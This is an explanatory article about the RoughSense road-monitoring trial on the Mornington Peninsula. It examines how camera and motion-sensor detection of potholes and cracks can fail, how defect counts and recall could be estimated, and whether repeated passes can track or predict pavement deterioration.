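Bad weather causes further losses. Simulated bad weather lowered the score of PROBE's network by 10.8 percentage points and that of a rival network by 14.2. Real rain can be worse in some respects, since drops move on the windscreen and wet roads reflect the sky.

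Ghorbani and colleagues tested the effect of poor pictures by adding artificial blur, darkness and noise to their test photographs while leaving the detector unchanged. For potholes, mAP50 fell from 0.652 to 0.517 in low light and to 0.140 with motion blur. On the PCM photographs, motion blur and low light together reduced it from 0.541 to 0.061. Sharpening the pictures before detection with the team's restoration network, RMR-P, raised mAP50 from 0.140 to 0.427 for blurred potholes, but only from 0.061 to 0.139 for the blurred, dark PCM photographs. The researchers also found a few duplicate or neighbouring video frames across the training and test sets, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of performance in the field.

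Motion blur is a practical problem for a camera on a working van. At 60 km/h, the van travels 33 millimetres during an exposure of one five-hundredth of a second. A crack 3 millimetres wide that runs across the road blurs into a strip more than ten times its width and may fade into the background. A crack that runs along the road blurs mostly along its own length, so it stays easier to see. Shorter exposures reduce the blur but need more light.

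Image resolution also limits crack detection. Several of these detectors shrink their input to 640 pixels across. If the image covers a 5-metre width of road, each pixel represents about 8 millimetres, so a 3-millimetre crack occupies less than half a pixel, though it might still appear as a faint line. An image 1,920 pixels wide would give the same crack slightly more than one pixel but require more computing. RoughSense's ability to find fine cracks therefore depends heavily on its camera's resolution and exposure time, neither of which is public.

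Other errors come from things that look like damage. *iWatchRoad* (2025), a paper on mapping potholes from video, lists shadows, oil stains and utility covers among the things that a poorly trained network reports as potholes, since all of them can be dark patches on a grey road. Its developers reduced these errors by adding training images of such features without pothole labels. Sealed cracks are difficult because fresh bitumen makes a darker line than many open cracks do. Water can cause a false report when a damp patch looks like a hole. It can also cause a pothole to be missed, because a hole full of water may look like a harmless puddle.

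### Why one camera struggles to measure depth

A single picture records the direction of each point from the camera but not its distance. To estimate the size of a defect, software can assume the road is flat and calculate where each line of sight meets it. This works reasonably well for the length of a crack but fails inside a pothole, where the surface is an unknown distance below the assumed plane.

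The viewing angle makes a pothole's depth even harder to judge. Suppose a camera 2 metres above the road films a pothole 10 metres away and 30 centimetres long. A line of sight that just clears the near edge drops only 6 centimetres by the far edge. If the hole is 5 centimetres deep, the camera can see only the farthest 5 centimetres of its floor. If it is deeper than 6 centimetres, the floor is completely hidden, so an 8-centimetre hole and a 12-centimetre one look almost the same. From 5 metres away, the line of sight drops 12 centimetres across the hole, but the van's bonnet may block a view that close.

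A second camera helps because nearby points shift more than distant ones between the two pictures, and software can convert the shift into distance. Laser scanners and depth cameras measure distance more directly. *From Cloud to Edge* cites earlier research that measured potholes with Microsoft's Kinect, a depth sensor originally made for video games. Software can also estimate distance by comparing successive frames from one moving camera, but this requires very precise data on the camera's motion, which is hard to get in a shaking van. Neural networks trained on examples can estimate depth from a single picture, but they rely on cues such as shading, which change with the light.

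Sterling, whose company sells defect detection, acknowledges that the industry has had "limited success" in calculating the dimensions of defects from phone video. He says his company is developing cameras and software to measure them at up to 110 km/h. The partners in the RMIT trial list no laser scanner or depth camera in RoughSense and have not published any defect dimensions.

### Placing a defect on the map

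Software locates a defect by matching the time of a video frame to the satellite positions recorded around that moment. Satheesan and colleagues calculated each frame's time from its number and the frame rate, gave the detection the coordinates for that time, and assigned the frame's results to the nearest section of road.

Those coordinates give the position of the receiver in the vehicle. The defect may be 10 metres ahead, so an accurate system has to add that distance in the direction of travel. Many receivers update their position only once a second, and a van at 60 km/h covers nearly 17 metres in that time, so the software has to estimate the positions in between. At that speed, a 0.2-second difference between the camera's clock and the receiver's shifts the defect's recorded location by another 3.3 metres.

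Satellite positions are often wrong by several metres, especially near buildings and under trees. *Harnessing Smartphone Sensors for Enhanced Road Safety* (2024) mentions earlier work on crowd-sourced pothole detection that had to allow for these errors, unsynchronised sensors and differences between vehicles. An error of 4 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, can place a pothole on the wrong side of the road. It can also move the pothole from an arterial road to a council-run street beside it, which has a different road manager.

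Position errors also affect the count of defects. If the position is 4 metres too far north on one pass and 4 metres too far south on the next, the two records of a single pothole are 8 metres apart. Software that merges all records within 10 metres would count that pothole once, but it would also merge two real potholes 6 metres apart. Matching the van's track to a road map removes much of the sideways error but little of the error along the road. Landmarks in the video, such as a driveway or a signpost, can help show whether two records are of the same place. Sterling says his company aims for positions accurate to 20 centimetres, which would remove most of these problems if the equipment achieves that accuracy on ordinary roads.

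A system that uses both video and motion must also match a picture to a later jolt. If a pothole is a distance d ahead of the front wheels and the van travels at speed V, the delay is

t = d/V

The front wheels reach a pothole 10 metres ahead in 0.6 seconds at 60 km/h and 1.2 seconds at 30 km/h. At 60 km/h, the rear wheels reach it about 0.2 seconds later. *Robust Video-Based Pothole Detection and Area Estimation for Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) reports that the front of the study's vehicle hid the lower part of the picture. A pothole therefore disappears from view before a wheel reaches it, and the software has to predict the moment of impact from the van's speed.

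Braking or turning in that interval makes the prediction less accurate. A wider search window allows for this, but at 60 km/h every extra 0.2 seconds adds 3.3 metres of road, which may include an unrelated bump.

### Early and late fusion

In early fusion, a single model receives raw or lightly processed data from both sensors and learns which combinations indicate a defect. It might learn that a dark patch followed half a second later by two jolts is usually a pothole. Training it requires many examples in which both sensors recorded the same place with well-matched clocks, and engineers may have to retrain it if they replace the camera.

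In late fusion, separate software analyses each sensor's data, and a final step combines the results. Engineers can test and replace each part independently, but the final step receives only a summary from each sensor, so it can't use the original image to resolve conflicting results.

A simple example shows how late fusion can work. Suppose that 1% of the spots a system examines contain a pothole, so the odds of one are 1 to 99 before the sensors report anything. The camera software reports a pothole 20 times as often at spots that have one as at spots that don't, and for the motion software the ratio is 10 to 1. If both report a pothole, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by both ratios:

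Odds = (1/99) × 20 × 10 = 200/99

With both reports, the odds of a pothole are 200 to 99, which is a probability of 200/299, or about 67%. Potholes are so rare that either report alone would leave the probability low, at 17% with the camera's report and 9% with the motion report.

The multiplication is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent. At spots without a pothole, a false report from the camera mustn't make a false report from the motion sensor more likely. A manhole cover that sits a little below the road surface violates this condition because it appears as a dark, round shape in the picture and also jolts the van, so both sensors falsely report a pothole.

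Shared errors can greatly weaken the evidence from two matching reports. Suppose that each sensor reports 80% of potholes, and that at spots without a pothole the camera gives a false report 4% of the time and the motion sensor 8%. These rates give the ratios of 20 to 1 and 10 to 1. If the errors were independent, both sensors would give a false report at 0.32% of those spots. But if 2% of those spots have a sunken cover, and each sensor reports 80% of covers as potholes, both give a false report at about 1.4% of the spots, even with the same overall error rates. The combined ratio for two matching reports is then about 45 to 1 instead of 200 to 1, and the probability of a pothole drops from 67% to 31%.

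Engineers can reduce the problem by training the camera software to recognise covers. *M2S-RoAD* (2025), a dataset of camera and laser recordings, has separate labels for manholes and drains, and Satheesan and colleagues added a maintenance-hole label to their network. A map of known covers would also help.

When the camera shows a defect but the motion sensor records no jolt, the right interpretation depends on the type of defect. If the camera shows a pothole directly in a wheel's path, a missing jolt suggests that the pothole may well be a shadow. But a missing jolt is almost no evidence against a fine crack, because even a real one barely jolts the van. A fusion rule that counted a missing jolt as evidence against every kind of defect would discard many of the earliest signs of damage.

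### Does combining the sensors work better?

The strongest reported gain comes from a related task, classifying the road surface as asphalt, stone blocks or off-road. For *A New Dataset and Framework for Robust Road Surface Classification*, de Lima Costa, de Souza and colleagues (2026) drove a truck with a camera and five motion sensors on public roads in the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro. One network processes the pictures and another processes the motion data. A further stage combines their outputs and adjusts the weight given to each, so that the pictures can count for less at night, for example.

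The combined system was right 98.2% of the time, against 87.0% and 86.6% for two earlier methods. This comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. The method that scored 87.0%, which relies mainly on motion data, failed to identify any stone blocks or off-road surfaces correctly. A program that always answered "asphalt" would have got the same scores, because 87% of the test was asphalt. On an older and easier dataset, the combined system beat the better of the two methods by only 1.4 percentage points. De Lima Costa and colleagues conclude that the motion data mainly made the results more stable and wasn't the main source of accuracy. The systems were also tested on recognising surfaces that continue for hundreds of metres, which is a different problem from finding a pothole.

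Satheesan and colleagues applied late fusion to road damage itself, using data collected by a phone on a car's windscreen along 1.5 kilometres of road in the Toronto area. Their software rated each section of road separately from the video and the vibration, then combined the two ratings using a method called Dempster–Shafer theory. In several sections the pavement looked excellent but the vibration was strong, so the combined rating was lower than the visual one.

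The researchers suggest that the vibration revealed damage beneath the surface. Covers, joints or uneven construction could have caused the same vibration, and the team did not compare the combined ratings with a survey-grade instrument. The software ranked the sections against one another before combining the evidence, so some sections would have ranked worst even on a road in good condition. The test shows that the sensors provide different information, but not that the combined rating was more accurate. Satheesan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the sensors are independent, which may not be true in practice.

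There is less direct evidence for potholes. *Real-time pothole detection with onboard sensors and camera on vehicles* uses both a camera and an accelerometer but leaves combining them to future work.

Ghorbani and colleagues propose also using motion data to improve the pictures. Their restoration network can accept a short record of how a picture was degraded, such as the length and direction of the blur. On a real vehicle, software could estimate this from the exposure time, speed and motion-sensor readings. In their tests, the record came from the program that had added the blur, and in one comparison it made practically no difference. The mAP50 was 0.251 with the record and 0.252 from the picture alone. They leave tests with real vehicle data to future research.

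Gostar has also worked on multi-object tracking, which involves deciding which of many uncertain detections belong to the same object. Such methods could help a system count a pothole once when it appears in 20 video frames. But neither he nor Marzbani appears to have published a method for combining camera and motion evidence of road defects. The partners' release in Eco News refers only to "advanced sensor-data fusion" and doesn't specify whether RoughSense needs evidence from both sensors to record a defect or from just one.

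## What do 300 recorded defects show?

The partners reported more than 300 defects, but their rate of one every 3.7 kilometres implies about 270 sites. The total is at least 30 higher, whatever rule RoughSense uses to record a defect.

### Defects, sites and kilometres

Rounding could explain the whole gap. At 3.7 kilometres per site, 300 sites would take 1,110 kilometres of driving, which might well appear in a press release as 1,000. In that case, "defects" and "defect sites" could mean the same thing.

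The figures also fit if about one site in nine has a second defect, such as a crack beside a pothole. That share may even be low, because damage tends to cluster where a pavement is weak.

Repeat records are a less likely explanation. The van made repeat passes, according to the partners' release in Eco News, so a list that counted every repeat should be much longer than 300 entries. For example, if the van passed each of 270 sites four times and the system recorded a defect on half of those passes, the list would have 540 entries. The software or the researchers had probably merged most of the repeats, though a few may remain.

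The 1,000 kilometres is a bigger problem, because it could mean different stretches of road or total distance driven. Mornington Peninsula Shire's *Mornington Peninsula roads FAQs* lists around 1,450 kilometres of sealed roads and 373 of unsealed ones under the shire's management, and the state's roads are extra. The van could have covered 1,000 different kilometres, but that equals more than half of the shire's network, and a patrol van takes the same main roads to many of its jobs. Distance driven is more plausible, and it matches Flinos's report, which gives the rate per kilometre "driven". However, the van would then have driven only about 19 kilometres a working day. If it really drove 100 kilometres a day, it covered about 5,300 in the period, and the published figures describe less than a fifth of its driving.

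The density of sites differs tenfold between the two readings. If the van drove 1,000 different kilometres once, there were 0.27 sites per kilometre of road. If it drove the same 100 kilometres ten times, there were 2.7. In the second case, the van would also have found fewer new sites per kilometre driven as the trial went on, because later passes would mostly cover sites already on the list.

### What a count leaves out

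RMIT has published neither the precision of RoughSense (the share of its reports that are real) nor its recall (the share of real defects that it reports). The count can't supply them. Multiplying the number of reports by precision gives the number of correct reports, and dividing that by recall gives the number of defects on the road:

Real defects = reports × precision/recall

The same headline figure of 300 reports could reflect different numbers of real defects, depending on the system's precision and recall. If both were 90%, there would be 300 real defects. If precision were 90% but recall only 45%, there would be 600, and the system would have missed 330 of them. If precision were 50% and recall 75%, there would be 200 real defects, and half of the reports would be false.

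Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone only has to visit a random sample of the reported sites. If 80 out of 100 were real defects, the estimate would be 80%, give or take about 8 percentage points. To measure recall, someone has to search the roads where the system reported nothing.

Many trials check only the defects that the software reports. West Sussex County Council's *New AI technology trial aims to make West Sussex road inspections safer* describes an English trial with cameras in eight inspection vehicles. The software uploads the defects it finds to the council's asset management system, where inspectors can check them. This can catch false reports, but an inspector who looks only at the software's findings won't discover a pothole that it missed.

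### The driver as a check

Mark Orlando, who drives the RACV van and flags defects by hand, can see the whole road ahead, so he can flag potholes that the software misses. But he also has to drive and watch traffic, and at 60 km/h the van reaches a pothole he notices 30 metres ahead in 1.8 seconds. He is likely to notice large potholes but overlook fine cracks. If he presses a button one second late, the flag is 17 metres out of place, which makes it harder to match to the system's record.

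The partners haven't said how Orlando flags a defect or whether he can see the system's alerts as he drives. If he can, some of his flags may only show that he agreed with an alert, and he would have less reason to flag a defect the system had already recorded. Either effect would make his flags less useful as an independent check.

Even trained inspectors who aren't driving often disagree. Xweather's *How accurate is RoadAI* reports a study in which two inspectors with the same training surveyed the same road on the same day. Their agreement score was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and each missed some defects that the other logged. Xweather, which sells RoadAI as an alternative to human inspection, stresses that the software's repeat surveys agreed better, at 0.63. But the higher score doesn't show that the software is accurate, because it could mistake the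 same manhole cover for a pothole every time.

A larger British trial suggests how many observers a reliable benchmark needs. *PAS 2161* (Muller, Brittain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research company TRL tested 25 road-monitoring technologies for the UK's Department for Transport. Nineteen highway engineers rated roads in three areas on a scale from 1 (no deterioration) to 5 (severe). A TRL employee drove them, at most two at a time, and offered them a break every half hour. TRL still discarded five of the 24 sets of ratings because they differed too much from the rest. It found that a representative result required at least five or six engineers. RoughSense might need fewer, because noting a pothole leaves less room for opinion than rating a road's general condition, but one busy driver is a weak benchmark for either task.

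### Estimating what both observers missed

An imperfect observer can still provide useful evidence about recall. Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals, and their solution is called capture-recapture. They catch and mark M animals, release them, and later catch n animals, of which m have marks. If the second catch is representative, the marked share of it should be close to the marked share of the whole population N:

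m/n ≈ M/N, so N ≈ nM/m

*On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* traces this formula to the mathematician Laplace, who used it in 1786 to estimate the population of France.

On a road, the system's records can stand in for the marked animals and the driver's flags for the second catch. Suppose the system records 270 defects, the driver flags 120, and 90 appear on both lists. These numbers are invented, as the partners haven't published the number of flags or matches. The estimated total is 270 × 120/90 = 360. Together the two lists contain 270 + 120 − 90 = 300 different defects, leaving about 60 that neither observer found. The system found 90 of the driver's 120 defects, so its estimated recall is 75%.

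With only 120 flags, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 67% to 83% for recall and about 325 to 400 for the total number of defects. The method also assumes that every record is a real defect, that the researchers match the two lists correctly, and that the driver is no more likely to flag a defect because the system found it. The table shows how the estimates change if one of these assumptions fails while the true figures stay at 360 defects and 75% recall.

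| What goes wrong | System | Driver | Both | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 270 | 120 | 90 | 360 | 75% |
| The driver sees alerts and flags 60 defects that he would have missed | 270 | 180 | 150 | 324 | 83% |
| Position errors hide 15 of the matches | 270 | 120 | 75 | 432 | 63% |
| The system also records 60 things that aren't defects | 330 | 120 | 90 | 440 | 75% |
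| The driver also flags 20 harmless patches that the system ignores | 270 | 140 | 90 | 420 | 64% |

The system's false reports inflate the total but don't affect its estimated recall, which depends only on what the driver flagged. The driver's mistakes make the system look worse than it is.

A further assumption is that defects are about equally easy to find, or at least that those hard for one observer aren't also hard for the other. This is almost certainly false here. Suppose the roads have 160 potholes and 600 fine cracks. The system and the driver each find 120 of the potholes, with 90 in common. The system also finds 150 of the cracks, and the driver flags none. The three totals are again 270, 120 and 90, so the formula gives 360 defects and a recall of 75%. The roads actually have 760 defects, of which the system has found 36%.

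Calculating each type separately would fix the estimate for potholes but not for cracks. For potholes, the formula gives 120 × 120/90 = 160, which is correct. For cracks, there are no flags and no matches, so the formula gives no answer. Orlando's flags could therefore support a reasonable estimate for large potholes, but they probably can't show how well RoughSense finds the fine cracks that matter most for early warning.

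The two observers are also linked because they share a van. Low sun or heavy rain can hide a pothole from the driver and the camera at the same moment, which makes the estimated total too low. But because both observers pass each defect at the same time, sharing a van helps meet the requirement that the population be "closed", with nothing entering or leaving between the two counts. Over two months, new potholes open and crews fill old ones, but researchers can largely avoid this problem by comparing the two lists pass by pass.

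Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults their inspectors missed, with mixed results. According to *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008), researchers commonly believe that the method underestimates the total and that adding inspectors helps. Individual estimates can be extremely high or low, according to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*.

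The basic formula also needs the number of defects both observers found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops alternatives for when only each inspector's own counts over a sample of items are available. For a road, the items could be 100-metre sections. RMIT has the original records, so it could match the two lists and publish the overlap.

### Is 300 a lot?

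The closest local comparison is an audit by the City of Whittlesea, a council on Melbourne's northern edge. Its officers inspected about 206 kilometres of state-run arterial roads and found 749 defects in October 2025, according to the council's *Enough is enough* (2026). In follow-up audits early in 2026, they found that the state had resolved only 42 of these and recorded another 553 as new. The council's total of 1,302 includes the 42 resolved defects, so 1,260 were outstanding. Some of the "new" defects may also have been there in October, since audits can miss defects.

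The October count is 3.6 defects per kilometre, about 12 times the RMIT figure of 0.3, but Whittlesea used a much broader definition of a defect. The City of Whittlesea's web page on the audit lists dumped rubbish, dead animals, overgrown vegetation and graffiti, none of which RoughSense is meant to record.

Wendy Lovell, an opposition member of the state's upper house, gave a breakdown in a speech recorded in Parliament of Victoria's *Wednesday, 18 February 2026* (2026). She counted 323 road-surface defects, 135 photographs of missing or damaged signs, 99 of overgrown grass and 97 of graffiti. Her categories add up to 806, not 749, perhaps because many of them count photographs. The 323 surface defects come to about 1.6 per kilometre, still five times the RMIT rate, though they include missing line markings as well as potholes and broken edges.

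The audit also had a different purpose. Whittlesea had maintained these roads under a contract that the state ended in 2023, and it used the results to demand better maintenance. Its officers were looking for defects and had good reason to record every one. The transport department replied, as quoted in North Central Review's *Call for urgent road fix* (2026), by promising roadside cleaning, sign repairs and vegetation clearing in the area as part of a $36.9 million program.

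Even if the definitions matched perfectly, the two figures wouldn't be directly comparable, because Whittlesea's 206 kilometres is a length of road and RMIT's 1,000 is probably a distance driven. If the van covered 200 kilometres of road five times, its 270 sites would be 1.35 per kilometre, not far below Whittlesea's 1.6. If it covered 1,000 different kilometres, either the peninsula's roads are in much better condition than Whittlesea's or RoughSense missed most of the damage. The published figures don't rule out any of these explanations.

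### Designing a fair test

A proper accuracy test would start with a sample of road from the area the van covers, including plenty of sections where RoughSense reported nothing. If recall is around 75%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes about 72 real defects. At 0.3 defects per kilometre, inspectors would have to search 240 kilometres to find them, and much farther to find 72 of each type. A practical test would therefore include extra sections of damaged road and adjust the results to reflect the whole network. TRL also chose its British routes to include every level of damage, even though this made them unrepresentative.

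Inspectors would then walk each section, with traffic control where necessary, and record the position, type and dimensions of every defect. At least two inspectors should do this separately and then resolve any differences between their records. They would need to visit within a day or two of the van, because potholes can grow quickly and crews may fill them. Muller and colleagues report that TRL asked councils to avoid maintenance on the test routes during the survey period, and excluded from the analysis any lengths of road that the councils had repaired anyway.

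The checking should be blind on both sides. The inspectors shouldn't see what RoughSense reported, and RMIT should fix the software version, the minimum confidence score and the rule for matching locations before it sees the inspectors' results. Otherwise the team could, even unintentionally, choose the settings that score best. TRL gave the companies about 20% of the engineers' ratings to calibrate their systems and withheld the rest. When the first results were disappointing, it released all the ratings for one area, Essex, and excluded Essex from the scoring. Orlando's flags would also have to be left out of RoughSense's results, or the test would measure the van and its driver together.

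RMIT should report accuracy for a single pass as well as for the whole trial. If the system has an independent 50% chance of finding a pothole on each pass, it has an 87.5% chance of finding it at least once in three passes. But false reports also build up over repeated passes, so a long trial can have high recall and low precision.

An overall score could still hide the most important failures. In the British benchmark, 99% of the 100-metre lengths fell into the three mildest categories. A system that rated all of those correctly and every length in the two most severe categories wrongly would have matched the engineers on 99% of lengths. Its average recall across the five categories would have been 60%, well above the trial's pass mark of 40%.

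RoughSense's results should include separate precision and recall figures for fine cracks, crocodile cracking, ruts and potholes. They should also separate smaller potholes from those big enough to require repair under the typical council rule that Sterling describes. A council could use recall for the larger holes to work out what share of required repairs the van would miss. Recall for the smaller holes and fine cracks would test the claim of early detection.

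## Can repeated passes show damage getting worse?

Hormoz Marzbani, the project's co-investigator, said in a release published by Eco News that repeat passes over the same stretch of road "identified worsening potholes". The partners have not said how many potholes worsened, by how much, or how the team measured them. The claim is plausible because some potholes grow fast enough to show up in even crude measurements. Slower changes, which matter most for early warning, are much harder to separate from measurement error.

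### How a pothole forms

A dry pavement gets part of its strength from suction. Small amounts of water in the gaps between grains of soil or crushed rock pull the grains together, as in damp sand. When rain fills the gaps, the suction disappears and the grains slide past one another more easily.

*The mechanism of seepage prevention of polymer grouting repair for longitudinal cracks* models rain entering a pavement through a crack. In the model, the water pressure at the top of the soil base was between −67 and −57 kilopascals before the rain, where a negative value means suction. One day of rain removed most of that suction, raising the pressure to between −9.6 and 0 kilopascals. After two or three days, the pressure was above zero in places.

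Traffic then breaks up the weakened pavement. A passing tyre puts the trapped water under pressure, then creates suction as it moves on. According to *Study on Dynamic Response Characteristics of Saturated Asphalt Pavement under Multi-Field Coupling*, the repeated pressure and suction peel the bitumen away from the stones. Jaspreet Pooni says in the RMIT University article that water pooling under a cracked surface makes the pavement lift under traffic. A pothole can also start from below. The Conversation's *Suddenly dodging potholes after all this rain* describes water creating cavities under the asphalt, which breaks after enough cars have driven over it.

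A camera can record the broken surface near the end of this process and, if its pictures are sharp enough, the cracks at the start. Neither a camera nor an accelerometer can directly detect water in the base. The van might record a slight sag, or a muddy stain where traffic has pumped fine material up through a crack, but both can have harmless causes. The accelerometer becomes useful mainly once a tyre can drop into the hole.

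Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *ConTrack Distress Dataset*, used driving recorders on buses to observe more than 270 kilometres of city roads daily. They found that heavy rain could turn intact pavement into serious potholes within a day. A van that passed such a spot twice a week might record no damage there before the potholes formed.

### Matching the same defect

Before software can show that a defect has grown, it must identify the same defect in two pictures. *Cross-View and Cross-Time Tracking of Crack Evolution in Concrete* (2026) divides this problem into four tasks: aligning pictures taken from different viewpoints, separating the marked pixels into individual cracks, matching each crack to its earlier record, and distinguishing new growth from what was already there. A mistake in any of these tasks can look like growth. For example, if the software merges two neighbouring cracks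 in the later picture, it may record a much longer crack even though neither has changed.

Satellite positioning is too imprecise to match defects between passes on its own. Li and colleagues used location only to group pictures of the same scene, then matched visual features and corrected for the different viewpoints. They tracked more than 14,000 defects this way.

Missed detections also create false changes. Suppose each pass finds 75% of cracks and misses the rest at random. On a road with 100 unchanged cracks, the second pass would find about 19 that the first had missed, and would miss a similar number that the first had found. Software that compared only these two passes would wrongly record about 19 new cracks. In practice, both passes would tend to miss the same faint cracks, so the number would be lower.

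### Measuring growth

Software also needs a measure of severity, such as a crack's length or a pothole's area. *Robust Video-Based Pothole Detection and Area Estimation for Intelligent Vehicles* describes a method that tracks a pothole through video frames and uses the detector's confidence and the pothole's distance to refine the estimate of its area. This can reduce errors that vary from frame to frame, but not errors that last for the whole pass, such as when water hides part of the hole. Area also doesn't measure depth, so a pothole that only got deeper would seem unchanged.

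Whatever the measure, the change has to be larger than the measurement error. If a single pass has a typical error of σ, and the errors on different passes are independent, the typical error in the difference between two averages is

Error of the difference = σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of passes in each average. With an error of 15% and one pass each time, the difference has an error of 15% × √2, or about 21%. A pothole that really grew by 20% would be lost in the noise. Averaging eight passes before and eight after cuts the error to 7.5%, and the same growth then stands out clearly.

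RMIT hasn't published a figure for RoughSense, so the 15% is an assumption, but it is realistic for cheap equipment. *Estimating Pavement Roughness by Fusing Color and Depth Data* reports five repeat measurements on each of four 10-metre stretches, with typical variation below 20% of the average on all four. The phone apps that Yu, Fang and Wix tested in Melbourne varied by 7% to 29%.

Noise is a bigger problem when software monitors many sites at once. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 17% of unchanged sites would appear to worsen by at least 20% between two single passes. At that rate, roughly 47 of the trial's 270 or so sites could look like worsening potholes by chance. With eight passes before and eight after, the expected number falls to about one.

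Averaging works best when the damage happens suddenly, for example in a storm between the two sets of passes. If a pothole instead grows steadily by 20% over two months, the two monthly averages differ by only about 10%, because the first already includes some of the growth and the second includes passes made before the growth was complete. That difference is not much larger than the 7.5% error. Fitting a straight line through all 16 readings uses the data better, but the estimated two-month growth still has an error of about 12%, so about one unchanged pothole in 20 would appear to have grown by at least 20% by chance.

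Fast growth is much easier to detect. A round pothole that widens from 30 to 42 centimetres doubles in area, and even two single passes would usually show that. Marzbani's worsening potholes may well have grown this fast.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

More passes don't help if something shifts all the later readings in the same direction, as a change in driving line can. If a wheel clips the edge of a pothole on early passes and goes through the middle on later ones, the jolts get stronger even though the hole hasn't changed. A driver who notices a growing pothole may also start to avoid it, and the motion data would then suggest that the road had improved.

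A lasting change in speed has a similar effect. *On-Device Smartphone Vibration Analysis for Passenger-Car Ride Comfort Evaluation* describes tests at about 30 km/h on a route with more cobblestones and about 50 km/h on one with more asphalt. Because the speed and the surface changed together, the researchers couldn't tell how much each contributed to the difference in vibration. Roadworks that slowed the van for several weeks could cause the same problem on the peninsula.

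Over the trial's season, from late August to late October, the sun gets higher and shadows get shorter, which may change the software's estimate of a pothole's size. If the camera moves slightly in its mount or the detection software is updated, that could also alter every later measurement.

RMIT could look for such shifts by measuring objects of fixed size, such as manhole covers. If covers all over the peninsula seem to have grown by 10% since September, the error is in the measurement. Using more vehicles would also help, because their drivers wouldn't all take the same line along the road.

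Repairs interrupt the record. Once a crew has filled a pothole, the software has to recognise the patch and start a new series, or it will treat the repair as a pothole that improved on its own. Repairs could be frequent during the trial, because the state has doubled its pothole-repair target, with a deadline of January 2027, when the trial is due to end. Crews also tend to repair the worst potholes first, so the potholes with long, unbroken records will mostly be milder ones. Their average growth will understate how quickly potholes on the peninsula get worse.

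### From tracking to prediction

The partners claim that RoughSense detects early damage, tracks its growth and predicts failure, and each claim needs different evidence. To show early detection, RMIT would have to confirm that the faint cracks the system reports are real. To show tracking, the team would need repeated measurements of the same defects that agree with an inspector's. Prediction is harder still to show, because the system would have to identify which sites will fail before they do. Marzbani's remark about worsening potholes supports only the tracking claim, since those potholes already existed.

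A single survey is enough to plan repairs, as *Repair Lot Skyline* (2026) explains, but forecasting requires before-and-after observations of the same place.

Road agencies commonly make forecasts with a Markov chain. They sort stretches of road into a few condition states and estimate the probability of moving from one state to another in a given time. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the example ignores repairs:

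| Condition now | Sound next month | Cracked next month | Potholed next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Cracked | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Potholed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose that a road has 100 sections, of which 80 are sound, 15 are cracked and 5 have potholes. The expected numbers a month later are:

Sound = 80 × 0.95 = 76

Cracked = 80 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.90 = 17.5

Potholed = 15 × 0.10 + 5 = 6.5

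Applying the same table to these numbers gives about 72, 20 and 8 after two months. *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (2025) explains that the calculation needs only the present condition and the table of probabilities. An agency doesn't need a long history for each section, but it needs enough past observations to estimate the table.

The forecast is useful for budgeting but gives all 15 cracked sections the same 10% risk, so a crew can't use it to choose which one to visit. The basic model also doesn't account for how long a section has been cracked, though *Deep Learning-Based Pavement Performance Modeling Using Multiple Distress Indicators* (Gao, Han and Chen, 2026) mentions an extension that does.

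Gao and colleagues trained neural networks on past records to learn how roads deteriorate. One type, the LSTM, carries information forward from each time step to the next, so earlier conditions can influence the forecast. The training data covered 18 years and more than 100,000 sections of Texas road, whereas the RMIT and RACV trial used one van for two months.

Many of the forecasts were evaluated with R², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average condition. Such a model is easy to beat because a road that was rough last year is usually still rough this year. A forecast that repeats the last reading is often a much stronger baseline.

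### How accurate are the forecasts?

The closest published parallel to the van's task is a Shanghai study, *STGAN* (Tong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It used Li and colleagues' dataset of pictures taken from buses, trucks and inspection vehicles between April 2021 and June 2022. Readings were typically one to seven days apart, but most locations had fewer than ten. The network therefore also uses data from nearby defects, giving more weight to those whose place and time make them most informative.

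The network predicted a severity score on which severe damage starts at 5 and very severe damage at 10. Its average error in four test periods ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.18 to 0.46 for the best of four rival networks. The network was much less accurate for the most severe damage, which was rare and developed quickly.

These results are probably weaker than they look. The network wasn't compared with a "no change" forecast, which might have done well if most defects barely changed between readings. Tong and colleagues also show two pictures of one crack that looks much the same in both but scores 2.376 in one and 4.105 in the other. That difference is nearly ten times the network's largest average error, so the score isn't a reliable measure of growth for every defect.

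The team also set aside no separate data for choosing the network's settings, so the test results may have influenced those choices. Two stripped-down versions of the network have almost the same errors as two of the rival networks in all four periods. This looks like a copying mistake in one of the tables, and it makes the value of the network's individual parts hard to judge.

A more recent model, described in *A Diffusion-Based Digital Twin for Predicting Road Deterioration* (Pan, Du and Parlikad, 2026), includes weather, traffic and repairs. It simulated 160 kilometres of Chinese road in daily steps. Each day, a damaged patch of road can get worse, be repaired or stay the same, with probabilities that depend on its surroundings and recent conditions. The average error was 9.3% for a pavement condition index, which combines several kinds of damage into one score. On American data with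 longer gaps between observations, the average error was 28.1%.

Even the lower error doesn't show that the model can predict individual potholes. Each cell in its grid is 10 centimetres wide but 100 metres long, and an index can be nearly right when the model puts the damage in the wrong place.

Pan and colleagues conclude that about 50 days of past weather works best for short-term forecasts. The evidence for that exact length is weak, since the index error stayed between 9.26% and 9.34% for every period they tried from 30 to 70 days. Leaving out weather and traffic raised the index error only to 9.35%, but it raised the error in the area of damage from 4.5% to 6.7%. In their simulation, potholes appeared suddenly around peaks in rainfall, and some repaired areas later showed new damage.

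### What two months of data can support

RMIT could already use its first two months of data to measure how noisy RoughSense is. Passes over the same site a day or two apart in dry weather should give nearly the same reading, so the differences between them are mostly error. The team could then estimate how much growth it can reliably detect at a site with a given number of passes. It could also report potholes that grew by much more than that, ideally with pictures and an inspector's measurements.

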